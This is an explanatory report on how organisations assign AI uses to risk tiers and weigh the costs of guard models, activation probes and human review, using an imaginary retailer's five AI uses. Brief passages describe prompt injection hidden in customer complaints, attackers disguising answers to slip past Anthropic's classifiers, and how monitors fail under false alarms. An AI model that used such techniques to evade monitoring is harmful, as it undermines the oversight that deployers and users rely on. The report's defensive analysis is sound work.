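# How organisations decide which AI uses get extra safety checks

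## What is being decided, and by whom?

Risk tiering means sorting an organisation's uses of artificial intelligence (AI) into classes, such as low, medium and high risk, and keeping the most demanding safety checks for the top class. Organisations do this because they run more AI than they can examine closely. Few people have the skill to review a system, and they have other work. Automatic checks on a running system take computing power and make its users wait. Someone therefore has to choose which uses get more than the standard checks.

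The deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work or services, decides which uses get extra safety checks. A provider develops an AI model or system and supplies it to others. The deployer assigns each use case a risk tier, which determines the checks it must pass. A use case is one particular purpose for which the deployer uses AI, with its own users, data and consequences, and two use cases may well run on the same model.

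When AI systems are sorted by use, the most sophisticated system does not necessarily land in the highest tier. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, illustrates this in a framework for its examiners. The OCC (2026) observes that a simple rules-based agent with authority to start transactions could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

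An imaginary online retailer with five uses of AI makes the choice concrete.

| Use case | What it does | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting summariser | Turns recordings of internal meetings into notes | The notes credit a decision to the wrong person, or a confidential remark reaches a wider mailing list |
| Code-completion tool | Suggests code to the company's programmers as they type | A programmer accepts a suggestion with a security flaw in it |
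| Staff-records assistant | Answers managers' questions by searching personnel files | A manager sees a colleague's medical or pay details |
| Applicant ranker | Scores job applications and puts them in order for recruiters | Qualified people end up so far down the list that no recruiter reads their applications |
| Refund agent | Reads customers' complaints and pays refunds on its own | It pays fraudulent claims, or refuses valid ones, hundreds of times before anyone notices |

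Few people would give the summariser and the ranker the same scrutiny. The code-completion tool is harder to place. It never deals with customers, but its suggestions can end up in the software that takes every customer's payment. The Responsible AI Institute gives coding assistants a supplementary assessment for similar reasons: their output is executable and they have direct access to other systems (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026, *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*).

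### The origin in banking

Banks faced the same problem earlier with the statistical models they use to approve loans, value assets and work out how much capital to hold. On April 4, 2011, the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, issued a supervisory letter known as SR 11-7, *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). In the attached text, the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), the two regulators asked that the rigour of a model's validation (checking that it performs as intended) match the model's complexity and its importance to the bank. They did not prescribe a set of tiers.

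Banks put that principle into practice by sorting models into tiers. Drawing on their experience as consultants and former supervisors, Kiritz, Ravitz and Levonian report in *Model risk tiering* that nearly all financial firms place models in several tiers rather than ranking them individually. They also found that the tools for assigning tiers mostly organise people's judgement and do not measure risk directly. In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks* explicitly calls for a model inventory and a "risk-based tiering approach".

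On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation jointly issued SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), to replace SR 11-7. Several commentators have reported that the new guidance leaves out the AI systems now spreading fastest. A footnote describes generative AI (systems that produce text, code or images) and agentic AI (systems that take actions towards a goal) as "novel and rapidly evolving" and therefore "not within the scope of this guidance". The principles apply to traditional statistical models and to other kinds of AI. The regulators leave each bank to choose suitable controls for excluded systems through its own risk management. The guidance is not binding, and the regulators expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

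If a bank ran the retailer's five uses, SR 26-2 would probably not cover four of them, because today's summarisers, code tools, search assistants and refund agents are generative or agentic. It could cover the fifth, the applicant ranker, if a conventional scoring model does the ranking rather than a language model. Other organisations do almost the reverse. Stanford University's *AI Security Framework (AISF)* covers generative tools and agents but excludes traditional statistical models that do not adapt to new data, leaving those to the university's ordinary data and change controls. The distinction doesn't help applicants, since a fixed formula can reject a good candidate as surely as a language model can.

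Bank supervisors have since begun to fill the gap. When the OCC withdrew the 2011 guidance, it said that the agencies planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. In September 2026 the umbrella group of the state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions and risk tiers that examiners may use (Pape, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, 2026). On November 4 the OCC issued its own framework for examiners in a bulletin, *Super Intelligence* (2026), whose title is the US government's current term for AI in general. The bulletin creates no new duties for banks, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), but it shows them what an examiner may look for.

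### Two kinds of extra check

A high tier can lead to two different kinds of check. In an intake review, people examine a use case before it goes live. The review may include an impact assessment (a written account of who could be harmed and how), tests of the system, and formal sign-off by someone with the authority to refuse. Runtime screening means checking inputs, outputs or actions while the system is in use. Software can do this, often using a guard model, a separate model that classifies inputs or outputs as acceptable or unacceptable. People can also do it, for instance by approving each output before it takes effect.

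Guard models and reviewers catch different problems. Suppose the applicant ranker marks down everyone with a gap in their employment history. A guard model that inspects scores one at a time would miss this because no single score looks wrong, but a reviewer who runs a few thousand test applications through the tool can see the pattern. With the refund agent, a customer may hide instructions in a complaint, an attack known as prompt injection, and reviewers cannot read a message that nobody has sent yet. *Risk Tiering AI Use Case* (Kaganovich and Chuvakin, 2026) recommends guarding against such attacks with a filter that inspects every prompt and every response. Kaganovich and Chuvakin, who advise customers on security at Google Cloud, warn that a company isn't really protected if it filters what people type into its web page but lets other programs reach the model directly.

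Human oversight can be stricter or looser. In Morrison Foerster's summary of the OCC's terms, a human in the loop reviews and approves an output before anyone uses it. A human on the loop watches the system and can step in. For example, a clerk who confirms each refund is in the loop, while a supervisor who follows the day's refunds on a screen and can halt the agent is on the loop. Neither arrangement guarantees meaningful oversight. Kaganovich and Chuvakin argue that a reviewer needs the competence and time to assess what the system produced, and that without them the system is in effect autonomous, even if a person formally approves its output.

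Intake review takes staff time and delays the launch, but the work is much the same whether ten people use the tool or ten thousand. Runtime screening adds computing, waiting or work for a reviewer to every request, so the total grows with use. A deployer may therefore reasonably choose one without the other. The code-completion tool makes suggestions all day, and its users would notice even a short pause before each one, so a thorough review before launch may suit it better than heavy screening afterwards.

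At Stanford University, whether a system needs institutional review before launch depends on its risk tier and on whether it comes from an outside supplier that the university has not approved. Much of the supervision after launch depends instead on whom the agent serves. A moderate-risk agent that deals with the public can go live on its deployer's own certification, but the university calls for limits on its output and for real-time monitoring. A high-risk agent that works for one employee must pass a formal Data Risk Assessment, but the launch requirements list real-time monitoring only for agents that serve a department or the public.

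Checks during use can to some extent substitute for checks beforehand. The Federal Reserve and other regulators accept in SR 26-2 that organisations may start using a model before validation is complete if the business need is urgent. The regulators suggest limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely in the meantime.

### From registration to reclassification

Published schemes follow much the same order. Someone registers the use, answers a questionnaire about it, gets a tier, completes the checks for that tier and launches the system. If it later changes significantly, it is classified again.

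Registering an AI use case means entering it in the inventory, the deployer's list of its AI use cases. The person who wants the tool, or the manager whose department will use it, normally starts the process. In the bank scheme of 2011, the Federal Reserve and OCC made the "model owner" in the business unit responsible for reporting new or changed models, and wanted one party to keep the list for the whole firm. Each entry recorded the model's purpose, its expected use, any restrictions, and the names of the people responsible for developing and validating it. AI is harder to track than a bank's loan models because an employee can start using a chatbot without asking anyone, and a use that is never registered isn't assigned a tier. Kaganovich and Chuvakin advise companies to search for such "shadow AI" and not to rely on a policy against it.

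The same owner usually answers the questionnaire. It typically covers how sensitive the data is, whom a mistake would affect, how much the system does without human approval, and whether anyone can undo the result. Liu and colleagues use twelve such dimensions, each with a low, medium and high answer. There are several ways to turn the answers into a tier. Most answers for the refund agent point to a higher tier, because it moves money without human approval, it deals with people outside the company, and a payment to a fraudster is hard to recover.

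Organisations differ most over who makes the final decision on the tier. At Stanford University, the individual or department behind the system picks low, moderate or high. If they pick low or moderate and the tool does not come from an unapproved supplier, they certify the checklist and launch at once. Stanford chose this approach to avoid a bottleneck, and anyone who certifies inaccurately may be disciplined. Under the 2011 guidance for banks, by contrast, a business unit owned its models, but separate risk-control staff managed the validation process, and the validators were to have no stake in the outcome. The Federal Reserve and OCC had noticed that users are less likely to challenge a model's result when it benefits them, and a manager who fills in a questionnaire about a tool they are eager to have is in much the same position.

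The risk tier then determines which safeguards an agent needs. In the scheme by Liu and colleagues, a low-risk agent needs documentation, basic human oversight and logs of what it did. The middle tier adds safeguards such as limits on the agent's behaviour and a way to shut it off, and the top tier can require outside validation. Specialists carry out the reviews that an owner cannot do alone. At Stanford University, for example, the general counsel's office and the communications team have a say in what a public-facing agent discloses about itself. When a reviewing body rejects a system, it must record why and what changes would resolve the problem, and the deployer can then revise and resubmit.

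The owner approves an AI use to go live in the lowest tiers, and a reviewer or committee does so in the higher ones. For banks, the Federal Reserve and OCC let control staff temporarily waive the usual validation if other safeguards applied, such as a deadline for completing it. They also let those staff restrict a model's use.

After launch, the owner has to notice when the original answers no longer hold. Stanford University lists changes that call for reclassification, including access to new data, permission to write as well as read, a wider audience, a different underlying model, and an incident that exposes an unknown risk. The retailer's meeting summariser would need another review if the sales team began sending its notes to clients, as would the staff-records assistant if it were allowed to edit the files it searches. When one agent can call on another, Stanford applies the controls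 of the more exposed category to both, and Liu and colleagues likewise give a group of agents the highest tier of any member.

Some of these changes come from a software supplier, which may replace the model behind the code-completion tool or add an AI feature to a product the retailer bought years ago. The owner may learn of the change late or not at all. Periodic review is one safeguard. Under the 2011 guidance, banks were to review every model at least once a year, even if no one had reported a change, and internal auditors were to check that the inventory was accurate and complete.

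## What do extra checks cost in delay, computing and staff time?

The delay and computing that a runtime check adds depend mainly on the size of the checking model and on how much text it reads and writes. Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They process a whole message more or less at once but write one token at a time, and each new token needs another pass through the model. A check that answers with a single word is therefore much faster than one that writes a paragraph first.

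### Small classifiers and guard models

Running a small classifier on a text embedding is one of the least computationally demanding ways to check a message. An embedding model turns the message into a fixed list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the classifier turns that list into a probability of harm. *Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) used an embedding model with 33 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), tiny by current standards. On a Tesla T4, a widely available graphics processor (GPU), the embedding took 35 milliseconds (ms) and the fastest classifier added about 2 ms. The choice of classifier made little difference to the delay unless the classifier was large. A random forest of 500 decision trees raised the total to 167 ms.

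Live requests took longer. Ahmed and colleagues timed the whole process on 100 prompts from their test set of attacks and harmless requests. The two fastest versions had median delays near 41 ms, but their 99th percentiles, the delays that only the slowest 1% of requests exceed, were 285 and 326 ms. With 100 prompts, the 99th percentile depends on one or two requests, so these figures are evidence that long waits sometimes happen but are poor estimates of how long they last. The paper also gives two averages for one of the classifiers, 55 ms and 65 ms, so small differences between the versions mean little.

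Most guard models are language models hundreds of times larger than that embedding model. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) timed three public guard models on an RTX 3090, a gaming GPU. The 1,420 test prompts were harmful requests from three public collections, ordinary instructions, and harmless questions that look dangerous. WildGuard (7 billion parameters) took 50 ms, Llama Guard 3 (8 billion) took 74 ms, and ShieldGemma (9 billion) took 90 ms.

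ShieldGemma, the slowest guard model, was also the least accurate. When each model was set to wrongly flag 1% of the harmless prompts, ShieldGemma caught 30% of the harmful ones and WildGuard caught 99.6%. A longer delay doesn't necessarily give a deployer a better check.

Some guard models reason in writing before they give a verdict. They can handle subtler cases, but the writing takes time. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *REALGUARD*, tested one such model, GuardReasoner, on nine public safety benchmarks. The version with 8 billion parameters wrote about 285 tokens per input and took 792 ms. Their own design reasons in internal lists of numbers and writes only about 15 tokens. It took 57 ms and was slightly more accurate. If an auditor later wants an explanation, a second model can write one in about 245 ms. These times are averages per input from batches of eight, so a single user's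 wait could differ.

Another solution is to give the verdict first. Avinash, Pareek and Hada (2025), in *Protect*, describe a guard model from their company, FutureAGI, that writes a label and then an explanation. Over 1,024 texts, the median time to the label was 65 ms, while the full reply took 653 ms. Software can block or release the message as soon as the label appears and log the explanation. But an explanation written after the verdict cannot improve it. The median time for audio clips was 105 ms, but the slowest 1% took more than 380 ms.

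Measurements from different papers are hard to compare, even when they concern the same model.

| Test | WildGuard | Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Llorente-Saguer, on an RTX 3090 | 50 ms | 74 ms (version 3) |
| Liu, Li and colleagues, eight inputs at a time | 74 ms | 29 ms (version 3) |
| Avinash and colleagues, on an H100 data-centre GPU, with at most two tokens of output | 22 ms (median) | 28 ms (version 4, median) |

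WildGuard is faster than Llama Guard 3 in the first test but much slower in the second, probably partly because it wrote about 21 tokens per verdict there, while Llama Guard 3 wrote about three. To find out how much delay a guard model will add to its service, a deployer has to time the model on its own equipment, with messages of the length its customers send.

### Probes inside the main model

A probe is a small classifier that estimates whether text is harmful from the main model's activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer produces as the model processes the text. Because the main model already computes these activations, a probe can check the text without running a second language model.

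*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) shows why a probe needs so little computing. In a model with 46 layers, each producing 4,096 numbers per token, the probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, which takes about 377,000 operations per token. A guard model with 4 billion parameters needs about two operations per parameter, or 8 billion per token, which is roughly 21,000 times as many.

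Llorente-Saguer found that a probe added about 4 ms when the main model was already processing the prompt, and took 26 ms when a model had to process the prompt solely for the check. Those timings come from small models on a laptop GPU, so they can't be compared exactly with the guard models' 50 to 90 ms. The probe was also less accurate than the best guard models, catching about 80% of harmful prompts at the same 1% false-alarm rate.

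Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that checking everything with a second model as capable as the first could double the cost of a service. Their probes for spotting requests for help with cyberattacks were as accurate as much larger models, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Google already uses such probes on Gemini, its main AI model.

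A deployer could run many small probes at once without slowing the model much. Spanioli and David (2026), in *GateWatch*, attached 1,000 very small probes to a model with 9 billion parameters, and the server still handled 97–98% as much text per second as before. The probes were right about 80% of the time on average across 24 tasks. That may be accurate enough to choose which messages to check more closely, but a deployer would probably not want to block customers on that basis.

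Published estimates of what probes require tend to be too low. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) puts the added time at almost zero but treats that as a lower bound, because the estimate covers only the final calculation. It leaves out extracting the activations, holding them in memory and moving them to where the probe runs. Someone also has to refit the probe when the main model changes. When Llorente-Saguer applied a probe fitted to one version of Google's Gemma 3 model to the version trained to follow instructions, it caught 18% of harmful prompts, compared with 75% for a probe fitted to that version.

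Probes also need access to the inside of the model. The online retailer from the previous section could attach one to a model it runs on its own servers. If it rents the model from a provider over the internet, it normally sees only the text that goes in and comes out, so it must rely on the provider's probes or pay for its own guard model.

### Before, alongside or after the answer

The same 60 ms check can add 60 ms to a user's wait or nothing at all, depending on where it sits.

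If the check runs before the main model, the user waits for the check and then for the model. But a blocked request uses none of the main model's computing, and a prompt injection that the check recognises never reaches the model. This order makes sense for the refund agent, which reads text from strangers and can act on it.

A deployer can also start the check and the main model at the same time and hold back the answer until the check has finished. If the main model needs half a second to produce its first word, a 60 ms check adds no delay. The deployer still pays for the check, and when the check blocks a request, the computing the main model has already done is wasted. With an agent, the software must also hold back actions, such as issuing a refund, until the check has finished, because the check can't prevent an action that has already happened.

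Checks on the answer are harder to run without a noticeable delay. Chatbots usually show their replies word by word, and if a guard model has to see the finished reply first, a user who would have started reading after half a second may have to wait ten. The exchange classifier that Cunningham and colleagues built avoids this wait by checking the reply in batches of tokens while the main model is still writing. It stores its work on the earlier text so that it doesn't have to start again with every batch. If it flags a problem, the reply stops, although the user may already have read the beginning.

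Finally, a check can run after delivery, which adds no delay but can only limit the damage. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that the company, which develops ChatGPT, sometimes does this with an internal model that reasons about its safety policies. The company can still step in if the model later detects something unsafe. This would often be good enough for the retailer's meeting summariser, because someone can correct the notes or recall an email. It would suit the refund agent poorly, because its payments are hard to recover.

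Physical distance also adds delay. Ahmed and colleagues put the network delay of cloud moderation services at 100 to 300 ms, so a deployer that sends each message to an outside service may wait longer for the connection than for the check.

### How delay adds up in agents

An agent may take dozens of steps to finish one task, and each step often depends on the result of the one before. Suppose the refund agent takes 40 steps to settle a complicated complaint, such as looking up the order and comparing the photographs. If a 60 ms check runs on both the input and output of every step, the checks add 4.8 seconds (40 × 2 × 60 ms).

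The same arrangement would add more than a minute of delay with a reasoning guard model that takes 792 ms per check, and about a third of a second with a probe that takes 4 ms.

Whether a 4.8-second delay matters depends on the task. If each step takes the agent three seconds without the checks, the whole job takes two minutes and the checks lengthen it by 4%. A programmer waiting for a code suggestion would notice the delay, but a customer waiting for an email about a refund would not.

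A task with many checks is also more likely to hit an unusually slow one. If 1% of checks are unusually slow and the slow ones occur independently, a task with 80 checks has a 55% chance of including at least one. A deployer that looks only at the median delay of a single check will underestimate how often its agent stalls.

### Computing costs

The price of a check follows from the amount of text. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) sets this out as a formula, which in simplified form is:

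cost = (price per input token × tokens read) + (price per output token × tokens written × number of answers)

The last factor is there because some monitors give several answers about the same text and average them, to make the result steadier.

Harmful intent may only become clear over several messages, so some monitors reread the whole conversation every time a new message arrives. In a conversation of 40 messages with 500 tokens each, a monitor that reads each message once reads 20,000 tokens, while one that rereads the whole conversation each time reads 410,000, about 20 times as many. Doubling the conversation's length roughly quadruples the number of tokens this second monitor reads. Storing earlier computations, as Cunningham and colleagues do, can reduce the computing needed for rereading.

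A single check costs little. OpenAI's reasoning guard model, gpt-oss-safeguard, is free for anyone to download and run, and other companies offer it as a paid service. In December 2025, OpenRouter's page *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* listed one supplier at $0.07 per million input tokens and $0.20 per million output tokens. If the retailer sends the model 2,000 tokens, containing its refund policy and a complaint, and the model writes 300 tokens of reasoning, the check costs about two hundredths of a cent, or $200 for a million checks. It takes about 1.8 seconds at the speeds listed on the same page. A second supplier would take about 0.7 seconds and charge about 20% more. For a retailer of ordinary size, the delay would probably matter much more than the cost.

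The same checks are a considerable expense for the companies that develop the models, because they handle far more text. Two of them, Anthropic and OpenAI, have published figures. On February 3, 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced a set of guard models against requests for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). It introduced a successor that needs less computing in January 2026, and *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives the added computing for both. OpenAI's figure of October 29, 2025 covers its internal safety reasoning in "some of our recent launches". In August 2026 OpenAI also gave a figure for monitoring its riskiest work, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

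Anthropic reports the computing used by the checks relative to the model's own computing, while OpenAI's 2025 figure is a share of the total, including the checks. The last column of the table converts all figures to Anthropic's measure.

| Announced | Safeguard | Published figure | Added on top |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Anthropic: first Constitutional Classifiers | 23.7% extra | 23.7% |
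| October 2025 | OpenAI: safety reasoning in some launches | up to 16% of the total | up to 19% |
| January 2026 | Anthropic: successor classifiers | about 1% extra | about 1% |
| August 2026 | The Next Web on OpenAI: monitoring of its riskiest work | about 20% extra | about 20% |

The computing needed for Anthropic's checks rose before it fell. Attackers had learned to disguise answers so that they looked innocent without the question, so Anthropic's researchers introduced a guard model that read both sides of the conversation. This cut the rate of serious breaches by about half but needed 50% more computing than the original system. Computing use later fell, mostly because a probe now screens every exchange and passes only about 5.5% to a larger guard model. Cunningham and colleagues report that the final system uses 3.5% of the original's computing. Applied to the original's 23.7% overhead,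 that gives about 0.8%, which agrees well with the company's "roughly 1%".

That 1% is an estimate for traffic to one model, Claude Opus 4.0. The same safeguard would be a larger share of the bill for a smaller, cheaper model. The safeguard also looks for a narrow range of dangers. OpenAI's monitoring in 2026 covers more. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* describes probes and automated investigators that together follow a model's reasoning and tool use in real time. Anthropic's success therefore doesn't show that thorough monitoring now costs almost nothing.

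Deployers don't see most of these costs directly. OpenAI has said it will not bill customers for the 20%. But the developers built these safeguards to address their own concerns, such as weapons and cyberattacks. Anthropic's classifiers aren't designed to detect when the retailer's refund agent pays a false claim or its applicant ranker puts a good candidate last. The retailer has to provide any checks for those problems itself.

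### Staff time

Human approval is by far the most expensive runtime check. If the refund agent proposes 500 refunds a day and a clerk spends two minutes on each, the approvals take almost 17 hours a day, which is more than two full-time jobs. If the clerk costs the retailer $30 an hour, each approval costs $1, about 5,000 times as much as the reasoning guard model in the earlier example. The two minutes and the $30 are assumptions, but even if both were five times too high, each approval would still cost about 200 times as much as the guard model.

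The customer usually waits longer than the clerk's two minutes, because the case also spends time in a queue. A complaint that arrives in the evening may wait until morning. Human approval of every step would be impractical for a long task. Even at 30 seconds per step, an agent with 40 steps would spend 20 minutes waiting. Deployers can reduce the burden by asking for approval only before the step that matters, such as the payment.

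An automatic check that costs almost nothing to run can still take up a lot of staff time if it is often wrong, because someone may have to look at what it flags. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that software should settle the clear cases and send the borderline ones to a person or a slower model. They don't estimate how much staff time that would take, but one version of their classifier flagged 5.4% of harmless prompts. If the retailer received 10,000 harmless messages a day and sent every flag to a clerk, the clerk would have 540 false alarms to review, which would take 18 hours at two minutes each.

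Under OpenAI's new rules, as eWeek reports them, when an alert flags a process, the safety and research teams have 30 minutes to confirm that it is a false alarm, or the process stops. Someone qualified therefore has to be on call whenever the monitored systems are running. The 30 minutes is a limit, not an average, so it doesn't measure how much time staff spend on alerts.

The evidence on intake review is much weaker. The papers on guard models report delay in milliseconds, and the developers' announcements report computing use, but neither gives the hours that lawyers, security specialists and managers spend assessing a use case before launch. Without such records from hospitals, banks or other deployers, any figure for a typical review is a guess. A useful record would separate the hours people work on a review from the weeks a project waits for them, because more reviewers would shorten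 the wait, while a simpler questionnaire might do more to reduce the work.

A review adds less staff time per use when the system is used more often. If a review takes 40 hours in all and the code-completion tool then makes a million suggestions, the review adds about a seventh of a second of staff time per suggestion. If the retailer uses the applicant ranker for only 200 applications a year, a 40-hour review adds 12 minutes per application in the first year, which may be longer than a recruiter would need to read each one.

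## When is an extra check worth its cost?

An extra check is worthwhile when the harm it prevents outweighs, on average, the combined burden of running it and dealing with its false alarms. Doctors use the same reasoning to decide whom to test for a disease.

### The rule for a single request

Suppose a deployer is deciding whether to check every request an AI tool handles. Let p be the chance that a request leads to harm and L the loss when it does. The average loss per request is p × L. If the check stops a share d of the harms, it saves p × L × d per request on average.

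Each request costs c to check, including the value of any delay. The deployer also pays for false alarms. A share 1 − p of the requests is harmless, the check wrongly flags a share f of those, and each false alarm costs h in staff time or lost custom. The check pays when

p × L × d > c + (1 − p) × f × h

Solving for p gives the lowest chance of harm at which the check breaks even:

p = (c + f × h) / (d × L + f × h)

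In medicine this is called the "test threshold", below which doctors should not test a patient. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* (Böttcher and Felder, 2025) traces the idea to Peirce's 1884 paper on forecasting tornadoes. Pauker and Kassirer worked out the medical version in 1980, possibly without knowing of Peirce's paper.

The same comparison works for an intake review, where c is the cost of the whole review and p × L is the total harm the deployer expects over the life of the use case.

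### A chatbot and a hiring tool

The figures in these two cases are invented. The guard model's cost of $0.002 per request is ten times the price of the reasoning guard model in the earlier example, so that it can also cover the cost of delay.

| | Case A: customer-service chatbot | Case B: hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | 1,000,000 requests | 10,000 decisions |
| Chance of harm (p) | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 |
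| Loss per harm (L) | $20,000 | $5,000 |
| Check | Guard model | Human review |
| Share of harms stopped (d) | 80% | 50% |
| Cost per check (c) | $0.002 | $15 |
| False alarms (f and h) | 1%, at $2 each | Not counted |
| **Harm prevented** | **$160,000** | **$250,000** |
| **Cost of the check** | **about $22,000** | **$150,000** |

In case A, a million requests lead to ten harms, which cost $200,000 in total. The guard model stops eight of them. Running it costs $2,000, and its 10,000 false alarms cost another $20,000. The guard model would still break even if only one request in about 727,000 were harmful. Human review of every request, at $3 each, would cost $3 million, which is 15 times the cost of all ten harms, so it would waste money even if the reviewers missed nothing.

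Human review can be worth its cost in case B because an average hiring decision carries $50 of expected harm, compared with 20 cents for a chatbot request. The reviewers stop 50 of the 100 wrongful rejections. But the margin is thinner, and if a better model halved the rate of wrongful rejections to 0.5%, the same review would prevent only $125,000 of harm and would no longer be worth its cost.

Total harm may grow even as each decision gets safer. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of a review agency that halves its error rate but receives three times as many applications because of AI, so it makes 50% more harmful approvals.

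*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) expresses the condition for human review differently, in effect requiring that review lower the error rate by more than c / L. Case B meets this condition because review lowers the error rate by 0.5 percentage points and c / L is $15 / $5,000, or 0.3%. The error rate after review should include any mistakes that reviewers introduce, which case B ignores. If reviewers also overturned 5% of the 9,900 sound decisions, at a cost of $200 each, the gain from review would fall from $100,000 to $1,000.

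A deployer may not need to check every output, because some are more doubtful than others. Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, tested AI tools on six kinds of document work from financial services. Reviewers had to check all of a tool's output when it didn't indicate its confidence, but only 49% when it had to cite its sources and state its confidence. With that reduced checking, the remaining errors stayed within a 1% limit in 17 of 20 configurations. In case B, reviewing only the less certain half of the decisions would save $75,000. That would be better value than a full review if it still stopped at least 70% of the wrongful rejections that a full review stops.

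Ahuja also had the tools check their own work. This took 2.3 times as long as the plain version and did not detectably improve accuracy.

### Ten thousand alarms for eight harms

The guard model in case A flags about 10,000 harmless requests to catch eight harmful ones, so fewer than one alarm in a thousand is real. It judges 99% of harmless requests correctly, but there are so many of them that the other 1% set off far more alarms than the harmful requests do. Axelsson found in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that, for the same reason, the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for systems that detect computer break-ins.

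False alarms account for $20,000 of the check's $22,000 cost. Halving their number would save five times as much as making the guard model free to run.

A false alarm rate of 1% is realistic for some detectors. The detector in *SkillGate* (2026), which looks for malicious instruction files for coding agents, wrongly flagged 1.13% of 1,500 harmless files. Other detectors raise more false alarms. In *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), Llama Guard 3 caught 85% of the violations in a curated set and wrongly blocked 9% of harmless cases. At those rates in case A, it would prevent $170,000 of harm at a cost of about $182,000, so it would not be worth running. On a set of prompt injections against agents, it caught only 54% and wrongly blocked 10% of harmless cases. At those rates, it would prevent $108,000 of harm at a cost of about $202,000.

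Which detector is better can depend on how rare the harm is. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compares ways of detecting AI-generated images. If 1% of images are AI-generated, 57% of one detector's alerts would be correct, but only 13% would be correct for a combination of detectors. The combination's false alarm rate was 9.4 times as high. A deployer that tests detectors on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples may therefore choose the wrong one.

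People can still help in case A if they review only the requests the guard model flags. At $3 each, reviewing about 10,000 flagged requests costs $30,000 instead of $3 million. But a flag then prevents harm only if the reviewer agrees with it. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of payment checks in the main US food-assistance programme, assumes that AI flags 80% of the errors it can detect and that reviewers correct 80% of those, so 64% of detectable errors are fixed. In case A, the same rate would still prevent $128,000 of harm.

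But reviewers may not stay alert through a thousand false alarms. *Flow-by-Flow* cites evidence that human inspectors are especially likely to miss rare errors, so d can fall as p falls. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites measurements from a working security centre that received 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01% were real attacks. Staff in such centres often respond by adding exclusions, which permanently stop a detection rule from flagging certain activity. Exclusions reduce false alarms but can also let through an attack that looks like the excluded activity.

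### Spending a fixed budget

A check that prevents more harm than it costs may still be a poor use of money if another check would prevent more harm for the same amount. Suppose one company runs both the chatbot and the hiring tool and has $150,000 for checks. The hiring tool is riskier, with $500,000 of expected harm compared with the chatbot's $200,000. If the company ranks its uses by risk, it spends the whole budget on reviewing hiring decisions and prevents $250,000 of harm.

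The company can do better by ranking the checks by how much harm each prevents per dollar. The guard model prevents about $7.30 of harm per dollar and the human review about $1.70. If the company pays for the guard model first, it has $128,000 left, enough to review 85% of the hiring decisions. Together the two checks prevent about $373,000 of harm.

In *Evaluating and Improving Risk Formulas for Allocating Limited Budgets*, the risk analyst Tony Cox (2012) used simulations to compare ways to allocate a limited budget for reducing risks. Ranking by the size of the risk achieved as little as 60% of the possible risk reduction. Ranking by risk reduction per unit of cost achieved 98–100%, except with the smallest budgets.

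A cheap check can therefore belong on a low-tier use. The retailer's meeting summariser might be in the lowest tier, but a filter that spots medical details before the notes go out could easily be worth a fraction of a cent per meeting. A high tier, though, doesn't make a check effective. A filter for offensive language would do nothing about unfair scores from the applicant ranker, so its d there is zero. Similarly, in the food-assistance simulation, even if the AI flags every error it can detect, only ordinary review of the unflagged cases can find the types of error it can't.

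Ranking by harm prevented per dollar works less well when checks overlap. If two guard models catch the same eight harms in case A, the second adds nothing, although each looks cost-effective on its own. *What's Wrong with Hazard-Ranking Systems?* (Cox, 2009) argues that any priority list fails in this way when the effects of measures are correlated, and recommends choosing the measures as a set.

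*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) found such an overlap in practice. The study compared a filter on a model's inputs with the same filter plus a selective check on the model's answers. When both setups refused the same share of harmless requests, the extra check helped only slightly on one set of prompts and not consistently on another. For a second check, the relevant d is the share of harms it stops that the first one would have let through.

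### Risk matrices

Few organisations have figures for p, L and d, so many use a risk matrix instead, which is a grid that rates each combination of likelihood and severity, for example as low, medium or high. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) describes a version for AI with five levels each for likelihood and severity. Likelihood runs from under 1% to over 90%, and severity from mild inconvenience to a death or more than $10 million in damage.

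In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), Cox showed that grids that rate risks by likelihood and severity can put them in the wrong order. In a two-by-two grid, for example, likelihood might count as high above 50% a year and severity as high above $50,000. A risk that is high on only one measure is rated medium, and a risk that is low on both is rated low.

| Risk | Chance per year | Loss | Expected loss | Rating |
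|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff-records assistant reveals pay details | 40% | $45,000 | $18,000 | Low |
| Meeting summariser credits a decision to the wrong person | 60% | $5,000 | $3,000 | Medium |

The grid ranks the summariser first, although its expected loss is a sixth of the other's. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) repeats an example from Cox that uses a matrix from a US military standard. The matrix rates a leak of one ounce of fuel five times an hour as medium and a spill of ten pounds once a week as high, although the leak adds up to 52.5 pounds a week.

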